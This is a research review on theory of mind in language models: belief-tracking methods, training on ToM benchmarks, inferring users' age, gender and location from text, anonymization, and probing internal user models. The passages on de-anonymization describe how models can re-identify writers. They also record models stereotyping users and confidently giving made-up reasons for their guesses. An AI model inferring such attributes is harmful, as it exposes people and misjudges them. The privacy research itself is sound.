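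The team tested SimToM on BigToM and on ToMi, a collection of Sally-Anne stories generated from templates. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 26% when it answered directly, 74% with a chain of thought and 88% with SimToM. GPT-3.5 scored 67%, 34% and 81% in the same three conditions. GPT-4 gained almost nothing on BigToM because it was already at 89%.

GPT-3.5 did worse on ToMi's false-belief questions when a single prompt combined the two steps, scoring 59%. It scored 32% with two prompts when the first asked for general step-by-step reasoning instead of the character's perspective.

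Four people also did the filtering by hand, and GPT-3.5 then answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly in both collections. Wilf and colleagues conclude that models could nearly solve these tests if they were better at taking perspectives. But working out what the woman missed is most of the theory of mind the task requires. Once a person has done that, the model only has to report which milk a short text mentions.

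*Think Twice* removes the full story from the second prompt, but later versions don't always. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes an adaptation that keeps the story and tells the model to rely only on its notes. The model can still read about the oat milk, so results from one version may not apply to the other.

Hiding text also works only when the narrator knows everything. Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real-life situations, including a blog post whose writer wondered why a love interest had not replied to a message. GPT-3.5 used a passing mention of studying to suggest, correctly, that the person was busy with schoolwork, but in another case it invented the whole premise.

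### A belief record for each character

SymbolicToM, by Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, does the filtering outside the model. Suppose Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, and then Bob moves it to a box. To answer where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program does the following:

1. It reads one sentence at a time and updates a record of where everything really is.
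2. It works out who witnessed each event, which it takes to be everyone in the same place.
3. It updates the witnesses' records of the world, and their records of what the other witnesses believe. Bob's record of Alice's beliefs stays the same when he moves the celery, because she has left.
4. It retrieves Bob's record of Alice's beliefs, gives a language model the sentences behind it, and asks, "Where is the celery?"

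With this help, a version of GPT-3 gained 38 percentage points on ToMi, reaching 92%. Sclar and colleagues compared the program with models trained on ToMi, including a smaller GPT-3 that scored 98.5% after training on 6,000 examples. They then wrote stories with the same kinds of events in new arrangements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 100 stories of each type.

| | Two false-belief episodes in a row | Three characters, two of whom miss at least one move | Moves among four containers |
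|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 trained on ToMi | 51 | 68 | 32 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 62 | 97 |
| GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 | 36 | 37 |
| LLaMA-13B with SymbolicToM | 78 | 84 | 84 |

The trained model had evidently learned ToMi's story patterns. SymbolicToM held up because it has a hand-written rule that people know what happens in the room they are in. The reasoning about minds comes from that rule, so the gain shows that the combined system works, but not that the language model understands beliefs any better. The rule also fails outside these stories. As Sclar and colleagues point out, Anne does not witness everything that happens in the USA just by being there.

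### Working backward from actions

SimToM and SymbolicToM infer what a character believes from what she saw. People also infer beliefs from behavior. Bayesian theory of mind treats this second inference as a probability calculation.

Suppose a woman wants biscuits, and an observer thinks there is a 0.3 probability that she believes they are in the left cupboard. If she does believe this, the probability that she will open that cupboard is 0.9. If she doesn't, it is 0.1. She opens it. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the action, then divides by the total:

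(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The observer should now be 79% confident that she believes the biscuits are on the left. This figure depends on the observer knowing what she wants. If she might well be looking for a cup, she could open the left cupboard whatever she believes about the biscuits. Raising the second probability from 0.1 to 0.6 to account for this lowers the observer's confidence to about 39% (0.27 / 0.69), so the same action is much weaker evidence. A good method therefore has to consider beliefs and desires together.

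Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, have a language model suggest the possible beliefs and goals and estimate the probabilities, while a program does the arithmetic. AutoToM starts with only the last action and the fewest mental states that could answer the question. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state or an earlier action. It scores each version of the calculation by

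usefulness = −(uncertainty of the answer) − *α* × (number of mental states)

where *α* sets how much it penalizes complexity. The formula rewards confidence, not accuracy, so a bad estimate that happens to be confident could end the search too early.

The team used GPT-4o and five sets of questions. Hi-ToM has stories about people moving objects, with up to four nested beliefs. MMToM-QA is about someone searching a home, and MuMA-ToM is about people interacting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

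| | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77 | 82 | 44 | 64 | 50 |
| With SimToM | 80 | 78 | 51 | 48 | 71 |
| With AutoToM | 88 | 87 | 76 | 81 | 73 |

SimToM raised scores a lot on Hi-ToM but lowered them on two of the five benchmarks. AutoToM raised scores on all five, which is better evidence of a general method than any gain on ToMi alone. Its largest gain was on MMToM-QA, where the answer often depends on inferring a person's goal or belief from their search. As with SymbolicToM, though, the researchers supplied part of the theory of mind, in this case the assumption that beliefs and goals cause actions.

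Thought tracing is a looser version of the same idea. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) have a model write four hypotheses about a character's thoughts and update them as the story proceeds. After each action, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns the ratings into weights and may replace weak hypotheses with copies of stronger ones. The model then summarizes the hypotheses as notes, without having seen the question.

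On a reworded version of ToMi, this method raised GPT-4o's score from 60% to 76%, compared with 67% for a chain of thought. Removing the weighting lowered the score by only about 4 points, while removing the step that lists what the character perceived lowered it by 16. Most of the benefit seems to come from that step, which SimToM also relies on.

Models could also judge goals poorly. When someone repeatedly saw an object but kept searching, models often guessed that she wanted it. Her continued searching should count as evidence against that guess, because a person who had found what she wanted would probably stop.

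### When longer reasoning helps

Kim and colleagues also tested OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, which have a reasoning-effort setting. On the reworded ToMi stories, raising this setting changed which questions o3-mini answered correctly but hardly changed how many.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
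| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The larger models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested showed a similar trade-off. The most likely explanation for o3-mini's result is that it increasingly treated characters as mistaken. The pattern did not hold everywhere. More effort raised the larger model o1's average from 68% to 73%, including a gain on true beliefs, and raised o3-mini's score on MMToM-QA from 55% to 72%.

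Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In Ackerman's 2026 game, a model that always assumed others were ignorant would have failed. The best models became nearly perfect at judging what others knew once they could reason in writing, so longer reasoning can help some models with theory of mind.

### Training on generated stories

Training a model on theory of mind requires many questions with known answers. Melanie Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM in 2024 to generate them. A language model proposes characters, places and objects, and a search program tries sequences of actions to find stories that a chosen model answers questions about incorrectly. In one story, Brody moves a typewriter into a cardboard box while Lucas secretly watches, and then Evelyn moves it to a plastic bin. A language model can then rewrite the events as a more natural story.

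Generated questions can still contain shortcuts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, found that "yes" was the right answer to 22% of ExploreToM's questions and "no" to 4%. They left out the yes-or-no questions and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 other questions from ExploreToM and from newly generated Hi-ToM stories.

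The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program gave each response points for a correct answer and for following the required layout. Training then made the responses that scored above the average of the 16 more likely. The program did not score whether the reasoning made sense. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models to reproduce the correct answers without any reasoning.

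| Model | Training | Fourth-order questions | ToMi | ExploreToM, rewritten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 23.8% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 85.8% | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| | Answers only | 88.2% | 77.8% | 69.9% |
| 7 billion, long-context version | None | 17.8% | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| | Answers only | 93.7% | 81.1% | 75.6% |

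The training included neither fourth-order questions nor ToMi, so these gains carried over to new material. Some of the improvement may only reflect a better grasp of the task format, since the smallest model scored higher than the much larger one on two of the three tests before training.

After reinforcement learning, the models reached similar scores in very different ways. The long-context 7-billion-parameter model usually wrote out who had seen what. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to GPT-4o-mini, with the concluding sentence removed, GPT-4o-mini's fourth-order score rose from 31% to 77%. Smaller models mostly stopped writing out their reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%, and the two smallest models often just repeated the answer.

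These tests evidently don't require a model to write out anyone's beliefs. The small models might still track beliefs in their activations, as Llama-3-70B appeared to do in the story about Bob and Carla, but nobody looked for this here.

### Better modeling of minds, or of one story format

A model that has learned to work out what people know should still be able to do so when the story or the question changes. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, again with reinforcement learning. They tested every copy on all three datasets, on the longer stories of OpenToM, and on FANToM questions that require listing everyone who knows something. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

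| Trained on | Hi-ToM | ExploreToM | FANToM, two options | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chain of thought) | 44.4 | 57.5 | 27.0 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 56.9 | 18.5 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 85.1 | 14.5 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| FANToM, two options | 41.7 | 54.4 | 91.5 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| All three | 81.2 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each copy improved greatly on what it had trained on and hardly at all on anything else. The lack of improvement on lists is especially informative because they come from the same kind of conversation as the two-option questions. A list is marked wrong if one name is wrong, but a model that had really gone from 27% to over 90% at judging who knows what should have improved at least a little. The starting score of 27% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain may come from correcting a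 habit of choosing the wrong option.

The Hi-ToM results also suggest that the model had not learned to reason about beliefs, since a model that can follow four nested beliefs should be able to follow one. A copy trained on first- to third-order questions scored 94% on fourth-order questions but only 73% on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam think it exploited patterns in the templates that become more useful as the nesting gets deeper. Training on fourth-order questions alone lowered the first-order score from 66% to 35%.

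The more encouraging results from Lu and colleagues are consistent with this, since the gains appeared only where the stories and questions stayed close to the training. ToMi and Hi-ToM both use short template sentences about people who enter rooms, move objects and leave, and rewriting an ExploreToM story changes its wording but not its events. The models may still have learned something useful, because keeping track of who was present is a real part of theory of mind.

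Two further tests would separate the explanations better. One would train a model on stories with closed containers, then test it on stories with transparent ones. A model that had learned what people can know should adjust, while one that had learned the format should keep attributing false beliefs. The other would check whether training on questions improves a model's actions, such as what it tells a teammate. Neither training study included such a test. In *CoSToM*, which tried steering a model's early layers instead, Li and colleagues argue that training on theory-of-mind questions often fails to improve dialogue. It is also unknown whether models with more than 7 billion parameters would learn something more general from the same questions.

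## Guessing a writer's personal attributes from text

The tests described so far asked models about invented characters or partners in a game, but models can also infer facts about the real person who wrote a text. Attribute inference means working out facts such as someone's age, location or income from text that does not state them. Most of these facts are not mental states, but inferring them also means using what a person writes to work out something hidden about them.

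### Reddit comments and a hook turn

Much of the later work builds on *Beyond Memorization* by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023). They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. Two members of the team read the profiles and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases. The language models received only the comments and their dates, and made three guesses about each attribute.

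GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | Form of the answer | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Two options | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | Free text | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | Four options | 91.5% |
| Location | Free text | 86.2% |
| Age | Within five years | 78.3% |
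| Occupation | Free text | 71.6% |
| Education | Six options | 67.8% |
| Income | Five options | 62.5% |

The labeling took 112 hours of work, which the team valued at about $2,250. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20, so it was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The savings in time and money matter more than the accuracy, because a patient stranger could always have read one person's old comments, but not those of thousands of people.

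The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with what the two readers inferred, not with what the users reported. If GPT-4 and the readers took someone for a man for the same bad reason, the guess counted as correct. The readers found a reasonably certain answer for only 1,066 of the 4,160 possible attributes (520 users times eight), or about a quarter. The figure therefore applies to attributes that a careful person could work out, and is little evidence of how well GPT-4 guesses the rest.

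A model can guess a personal attribute from very little text. In one of the team's examples, modeled on real comments, the writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work and about always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 guessed that the writer lives in Melbourne. Hook turns, in which a driver turns right from the left-hand side of the road, are particularly associated with that city, and the writer travels to work regularly, so they probably live there.

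In another example, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six. The rest is arithmetic:

age = year of writing − 1969 + 6

The writer's estimated age is 60 if the comment was written in 2023, but 51 if it was written in 2014. In a harder version, the writer mentions being in first grade instead of being six, so the reader also has to know how old first-graders are.

### Where the clues come from

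Some writers nearly state an attribute outright, as when a doctoral student mentions finishing a master's degree. Other clues require local knowledge. One example comment mentions compulsory military training in Switzerland, which suggests the writer is a man because the country requires it only of men. Dialect can be just as revealing, since a comment full of words such as "leh" and "kaypoh" probably comes from Singapore, whatever its subject. Spelling, punctuation and formality are also clues, though usually much weaker ones.

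A model with a long record of someone's conversations can also infer attributes from what the person never mentions. In a 2026 column that The Indian Express reprinted, Brian X. Chen of the New York Times recounts asking chatbots what they had inferred about him. They put him in his early forties, largely because he never asked about late-night activities. Such omissions are informative only over many conversations, because nobody mentions most of their life in a single message.

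### Sound inference and stereotype

How far a clue supports a guess depends on how much more common it is among people who fit the guess than among people who don't:

odds after the clue = odds before × (rate among people who fit / rate among everyone else)

This ratio is very large for "hook turn" and Melbourne, but small for most clues about gender or age. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of men and 5% of women who use a chatbot ask it about Linux. If equal numbers of men and women use it, the odds are 2 to 1 that a user who asks about Linux is a man. Someone who always guessed "man" would be wrong about every woman who asked, which is a third of the cases.

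A stereotype can therefore have some statistical basis and still be poor grounds for a conclusion about one person. The mistake is to treat evidence that doubles the odds as though it multiplied them by a thousand, or to rely on an association that does not hold for the people in question. Context also matters. A writer who mentions hook turns probably lives in Melbourne if they are complaining about waiting for them, but probably doesn't if they are asking what a hook turn is.

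### Questions that contain no clue

What models do without useful evidence is the subject of a test by Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*. They gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told them to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. Each attribute had two possible values. The researchers considered the right response to be that the question does not reveal the answer, and calculated

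response rate = questions for which the model named a value / all questions

GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 almost always guessed the writer's attributes, while GPT-5 almost never did. When models guessed, they mostly chose white, urban, well-off and highly educated, and most models chose male more often than female. For a question about a cruise, one set of answers labeled the writer a woman because the writer was planning ahead.

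Because the prompt told the models to guess, these rates don't measure how often a chatbot guesses on its own, or whether such guesses change its answers. Some of the guesses may be reasonable. If most people who ask such questions online live in cities, "urban" will usually be right. But it would be right because of who uses the internet, so a model's explanation that cites the wording of a question about cruises as evidence is made up. The behavior does seem changeable, since guessing fell sharply in most models when Panda and colleagues added an instruction to abstain without evidence.

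### Real chat histories

Chatbot conversations differ from public posts, and until recently researchers had few that came with facts about the users. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella obtained the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, guess the users' personal attributes from the remaining messages.

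They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision (how many of the people the model called women were women) and recall (how many of the women it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages weighted by the size of each group.

| | Always naming the largest group | Conventional classifier | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
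| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is strong, partly because Brazilians wrote in Portuguese and no filter removed that text. The result for age is hardly better than a conventional classifier's.

Zaman and Garimella also report that, for gender and country, the first 5% of a history was typically enough for a correct answer that stayed correct. The gender result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that assumes everyone is a man until it finds evidence otherwise will be right about men from the first message. Consistent with this, the median share needed was 5% for men but 20% for women.

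The model correctly identified only half of the women, 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In a sample of 600 of its explanations, the researchers repeatedly found the assumptions that technical subjects mean a man, technical skill means a Westerner, fluent English means an American and contemporary interests mean a young person. Written explanations may not reveal how a model reached an answer, but the mistakes here are consistent with these assumptions. Of the 124 answers in one run that named a country outside the four, 113 were the United States or the United Kingdom.

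### Newer models and false confidence

More recent models still make such errors. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. Lee used answers that run against expectation, including a formal, hedged one by the 17-year-old and a casual one about hockey tickets by the 45-year-old. Random matching would get 33% right. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models estimated the 17-year-old's age without being given options.

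| Model | Matches correct | Average stated confidence | Estimated the 17-year-old's age correctly, within about three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Three texts are too few to establish an error rate, and running each one through a model dozens of times only shows how consistently the model handles that text. Lee also did not test people, who might have taken the teenager for an adult too. The findings about confidence are more useful. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be slightly more confident when it was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

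Adding a one-sentence reminder that writers may adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 63% to 84%. A student writing for a teacher has a reason to sound formal, and the model apparently did better once it accounted for this. The reminder had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

### Why "it was right" proves little

In 2026, reporters at The Straits Times invented a man called Marcus and gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini questions he might ask. The chatbots correctly identified many of his attributes. But the reporters knew those attributes when they wrote the questions, and one question was about a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The exercise shows that chatbots can find planted clues, though real users may not leave any.

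Chen's chatbots drew on real conversations, and some of their conclusions were sound. For example, a man who has drafted a contract for a nanny and repairs a German car probably has a good income. Other conclusions had weak support. Gemini concluded that Chen lived in one of the nicer parts of Oakland partly because he had asked how to repaint a rusty patio table, but people in most neighborhoods can own one.

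Chen's own judgment that the answers were impressively accurate is weak evidence. He did not count the wrong answers, and people whose chatbot guesses wrong are less likely to write about it. Many of the statements, such as that he is skeptical and a perfectionist, would also fit a large share of readers. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all the students in a class the same personality assessment but told them that each one was individual. On average, they rated it as highly accurate.

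People can also mistake depth for accuracy. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from their chats and computer use. On a scale from −3 to 3, its conclusions scored much higher for depth than those of an earlier method (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). A fair version of Chen's experiment would mix the chatbot's statements about him with statements about other people and test whether he could pick out the ones about him.

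### Removing the clues

Deleting revealing details from a text only partly protects the writer. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that masked names, places, dates, ages and numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, where the writer had nearly stated the fact, but only from 78% to 64% on those of medium difficulty. A mention of a "hook turn" can still reveal that the writer lives in Melbourne after the city's name is masked.

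In later work, Staab and colleagues used the guessing itself to find what to remove, a method that *GRASP* (2026) describes as an alternation between two models:

1. One model guesses the writer's attributes from the text.
2. Another rewrites the text to remove what gave them away.
3. The first model guesses again, and the process repeats.

Rewriting by a language model can turn "waiting for a hook turn" into "waiting to turn". According to *AgentStealth* (2025), this kind of rewriting can preserve more of a text's usefulness than commercial tools do. But a user who sends private text to a company's model for rewriting has already disclosed it, so several teams have tried models small enough to run at home. These models can ruin the text when they rewrite it, as *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports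 that training substantially improves small models' results on SynthPAI, a collection of artificial Reddit-style comments.

Text rewritten to fool one guesser may still reveal the writer's attributes to a better one. Rewriting also can't remove every clue, however much the rewriter is trained, because sometimes the clue is what the message is about. For example, a user who asks a chatbot what a hook turn is has to mention hook turns, even if the term is a clue.

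### Harm from right and wrong guesses

Correct guesses can expose people who thought they were anonymous. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 anonymized interviews with professionals. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told The Straits Times that she used a public AI tool to identify the speakers in a quarter of the interviews that mentioned specific scientific papers.

Wrong guesses cause a different kind of harm, and they harm the same people repeatedly. If a service chooses job advertisements by inferred gender, a woman who writes software may keep seeing advertisements meant for men and never learn why. If it uses writing style to decide who needs protections for minors, a teenager who writes formally could lose them. In Lee's matching test, DeepSeek V4 misidentified the 17-year-old as an adult in 90% of its attempts.

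A common safeguard is to act on a model's confident answers and send the doubtful ones to a person. For the three models that were more confident when wrong, this would have let through more of the errors and sent more of the correct answers for review. A model that acknowledges stereotyping afterward isn't necessarily more accurate either. When Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, but it had also made the most mistakes.

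A wrong guess also does more harm the longer it lasts. Zaman and Hoque (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that ChatGPT's memory feature summarized temporary symptoms as permanent diagnostic traits.

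## What models represent internally about their user

Researchers have looked for representations of the user inside language models to find out whether a chatbot forms guesses about its user without being asked, and whether its answers depend on those guesses.

### Probes for four attributes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B while building a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot infers about them. They needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they told language models to play particular kinds of user, such as an older person, and chat with the assistant.

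The researchers ran these conversations through Llama-2-Chat and trained two kinds of probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For the reading probes, they added the start of a sentence in which the chatbot guesses the attribute, then used the resulting activations. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot would reply. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

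They then used each probe's weights as a direction for steering the model. Steering toward "high socioeconomic status", for example, changed the flights it suggested for a trip to Hawaii. The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but steered better, so the best direction for reading an attribute isn't necessarily the best one for changing answers.

Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence that the model has a user model.

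### How much the wording gives away

A model playing a rich person will probably mention expensive things, so a probe could learn to detect those mentions even if the chatbot doesn't represent the person at all. Viegas (2024), one of the researchers on the project, raised this problem in a talk. If a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy. She asked whether the probe had captured an attribute of the user or only of the user's words. A message such as "I polish Rolls-Royces for a living" would help to distinguish these, because it mentions an expensive car without suggesting that the user is wealthy.

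Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately the words alone predict user attributes. He trained a simple classifier on short sequences of text from the same conversations, without Llama-2-Chat's activations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the reading probes for three of the four attributes.

| Attribute | Probe on the model's activations | Classifier that sees only the wording |
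|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Garg calls the accuracy of the wording-only classifier the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between the two. A probe can show that the model has worked something out only by using up some of this headroom:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

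Nobody knows the true ceiling for these conversations, so Garg set it to 1, which can only make the result lower. For gender, the formula gives

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

so the probe recovers a quarter of the headroom. For age it recovers nothing, and for education the result is negative. Even the quarter is doubtful. If the floor for gender were 0.94 instead of 0.92, the share would fall to zero, and all the published reading probes are within the margin of error of Garg's floor. The control probes all scored below it.

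This doesn't refute the idea of a user model, because a probe could also read gender with 94% accuracy from the activations of a model with a detailed picture of its user. But the role-played conversations reveal the attributes so plainly that the accuracies can hardly distinguish a model that has such a picture from one that doesn't. Garg concludes that they can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users' attributes.

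Garg's wording-only classifier dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 when he trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, presumably because some of the phrases it had learned were peculiar to GPT-3.5. A probe that stayed accurate across the same change would beat the classifier by a wider margin, which would be better evidence that it detects more than wording. Probes for whether a statement is true have passed a similar test. Garg trained a wording-only classifier on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested it on statements about Spanish translations, where it did no better than chance (0.49). The published probes reached 0.97 on the same test, which wording can't explain.

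### What steering adds

Garg's method measures how much we can conclude from a probe's accuracy, and he does not claim that it tests whether a model uses the information. Steering does test this, so his criticism of Chen and colleagues' probe accuracies does not undermine their steering results.

Steering experiments still don't establish what the direction represents. Steering along a direction that meant "this conversation is about luxury" would also produce more expensive flights, even if the direction didn't represent anyone as rich. Steering is more convincing when it changes several unrelated answers that would all depend on the same fact about a person. If steering toward "older" changed the advice on sleep, pensions and knee pain, a single topic would be a poor explanation.

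A successful push also doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction when nobody interferes with it. Researchers choose the strength of the push, and they may create activations that no real conversation would produce. It helps to compare the push with random pushes of the same size and to check whether the model's other assumptions about the user stay the same. More recent work does both.

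### Using the model's own guesses as the target

Probes like those of Chen and colleagues learn to predict who the user actually is, but a model's answers can depend only on who it infers the user to be, and that inference may be wrong. In the previous section's chat histories, for instance, Llama-3.3 misidentified half of the women as men. If a probe were trained on those users' true genders, many of its labels would differ from what the model had inferred.

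Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore trained their system on the model's own guesses. They call these guesses beliefs, by which they mean the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers about its user. The method works as follows:

1. They show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, education, emotional state and trust in AI. They vary the wording and the order of the options and average the results. The model might give "low income" a probability of 0.2, "middle" 0.7 and "high" 0.1.
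2. They run the conversation through the model again without the questions, and take the activations at one layer after the last token. This is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A trainable table of weights, *A*, compresses the list to 128 numbers.
4. A second copy of the same model gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation. Another trainable table, *B*, turns the 128 numbers back into a full-length list and adds it to the copy's activations.
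5. They adjust *A* and *B* until the copy gives the same probabilities as the original. Both copies of the model stay frozen, so neither can learn anything new.

In symbols, if *h* is the list of activations from the conversation,

*v* = *A* · *h*

new activations of the copy = old activations + *B* · *v*

The training reduces the mismatch between the original probabilities *p* and the copy's probabilities *q*,

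mismatch = sum over the options of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

which is zero when the two agree exactly. The copy can match the original only if the 128 numbers contain what it needs, because they are all it has from the conversation. They therefore act as a bottleneck that keeps the model's guesses about the user and discards most of the rest.

Holmov and colleagues trained the system on about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes could read the models' guesses almost as well from the 128 numbers as from the full activations.

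The researchers tested steering on pairs of groups, such as users the model took for men and users it took for women. For each pair, they averaged the 128 numbers within each group, steered the model with the difference between the two averages, and counted how often its multiple-choice answers flipped. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B over 86 pairs.

| What they added to the activations | Answers about the attribute that flipped |
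|---|---|
| The difference between groups in the 128 numbers | 78% |
| The difference between groups in the full activations | 21% |
| A random direction of the same size | 13% |

The 128 numbers also beat the full activations in the other two models, but by a smaller margin. Even random directions flipped 27% of Qwen3-8B's answers, so a figure like 78% would mean little without this control.

The comparison with the full activations is somewhat unfair, though. Step 5 trained *B* to change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about users, the same kind of question the flip test uses, while the full activations were not trained for this. Holmov and colleagues also show that steering can affect ordinary writing, changing the main character of a story and a film recommendation, but these are single examples, and the rate of such changes was not measured.

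They report, too, that a model's inferred view of the user's intent partly determines whether it refuses a request.

### Attributes that move together

Steering Llama-3.1-8B to change its answer about one attribute also flipped its answers about the other 12 an average of 37% of the time. That is about half the rate for the intended attribute, but nearly three times the rate at which steering in random directions flipped the attribute being tested.

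Some of this leakage may reflect how the model groups people rather than a fault in the method. The directions for four attributes, including trust in AI and whether the user is friendly or hostile, were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). If the model hardly distinguishes distrustful users from hostile ones, changing one guess will also change the other. Even so, this leakage makes the results harder to interpret, because a change in an answer after steering "income" might be due to another attribute that changed with it.

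The three models, trained by different organizations, also represented users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues rotated one model's 128 numbers to line up with another's, which let them transfer a guess about a user between models whose guesses had differed. The second model's guess changed to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation.

### The default user

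The 128 numbers varied surprisingly little between conversations. Holmov and colleagues call the average across conversations the "default user". In all three models, probes classified this average as a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and good intentions, but with high confidence only for the good intentions.

This resembles the guesses that Panda and colleagues got when they forced models to describe the writers of uninformative questions. The models described most of these writers as male and well-off. But the default user is an average over one collection of conversations, and Holmov and colleagues think the collection probably shaped it. It may reflect who typically used that chatbot as much as what a model assumes when it has no information about the user.

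The gender a model assumes by default also depends on how researchers test for it. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1 models to write a third-person story about the user, and the main character was almost always female. A multiple-choice question might suggest that the same model assumes the user is a man, so there may be no single default.

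### When the researcher supplies the clue

Many studies introduce a user attribute by stating it or hinting at it in the prompt. The researchers then know the right answer, but the results may not apply to users who never describe themselves. To test this, Holmov and colleagues put sentences that revealed an attribute in front of ordinary requests. They trained one set of probes on these prompts, following a 2025 approach by Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues, and another set on natural conversations. They then tested each set on both kinds of text. The table gives F1 scores, averaged equally over the possible values of each attribute.

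| Model | Trained on stated clues, tested on stated clues | Trained on stated clues, tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations, tested on stated clues | Trained on natural conversations, tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
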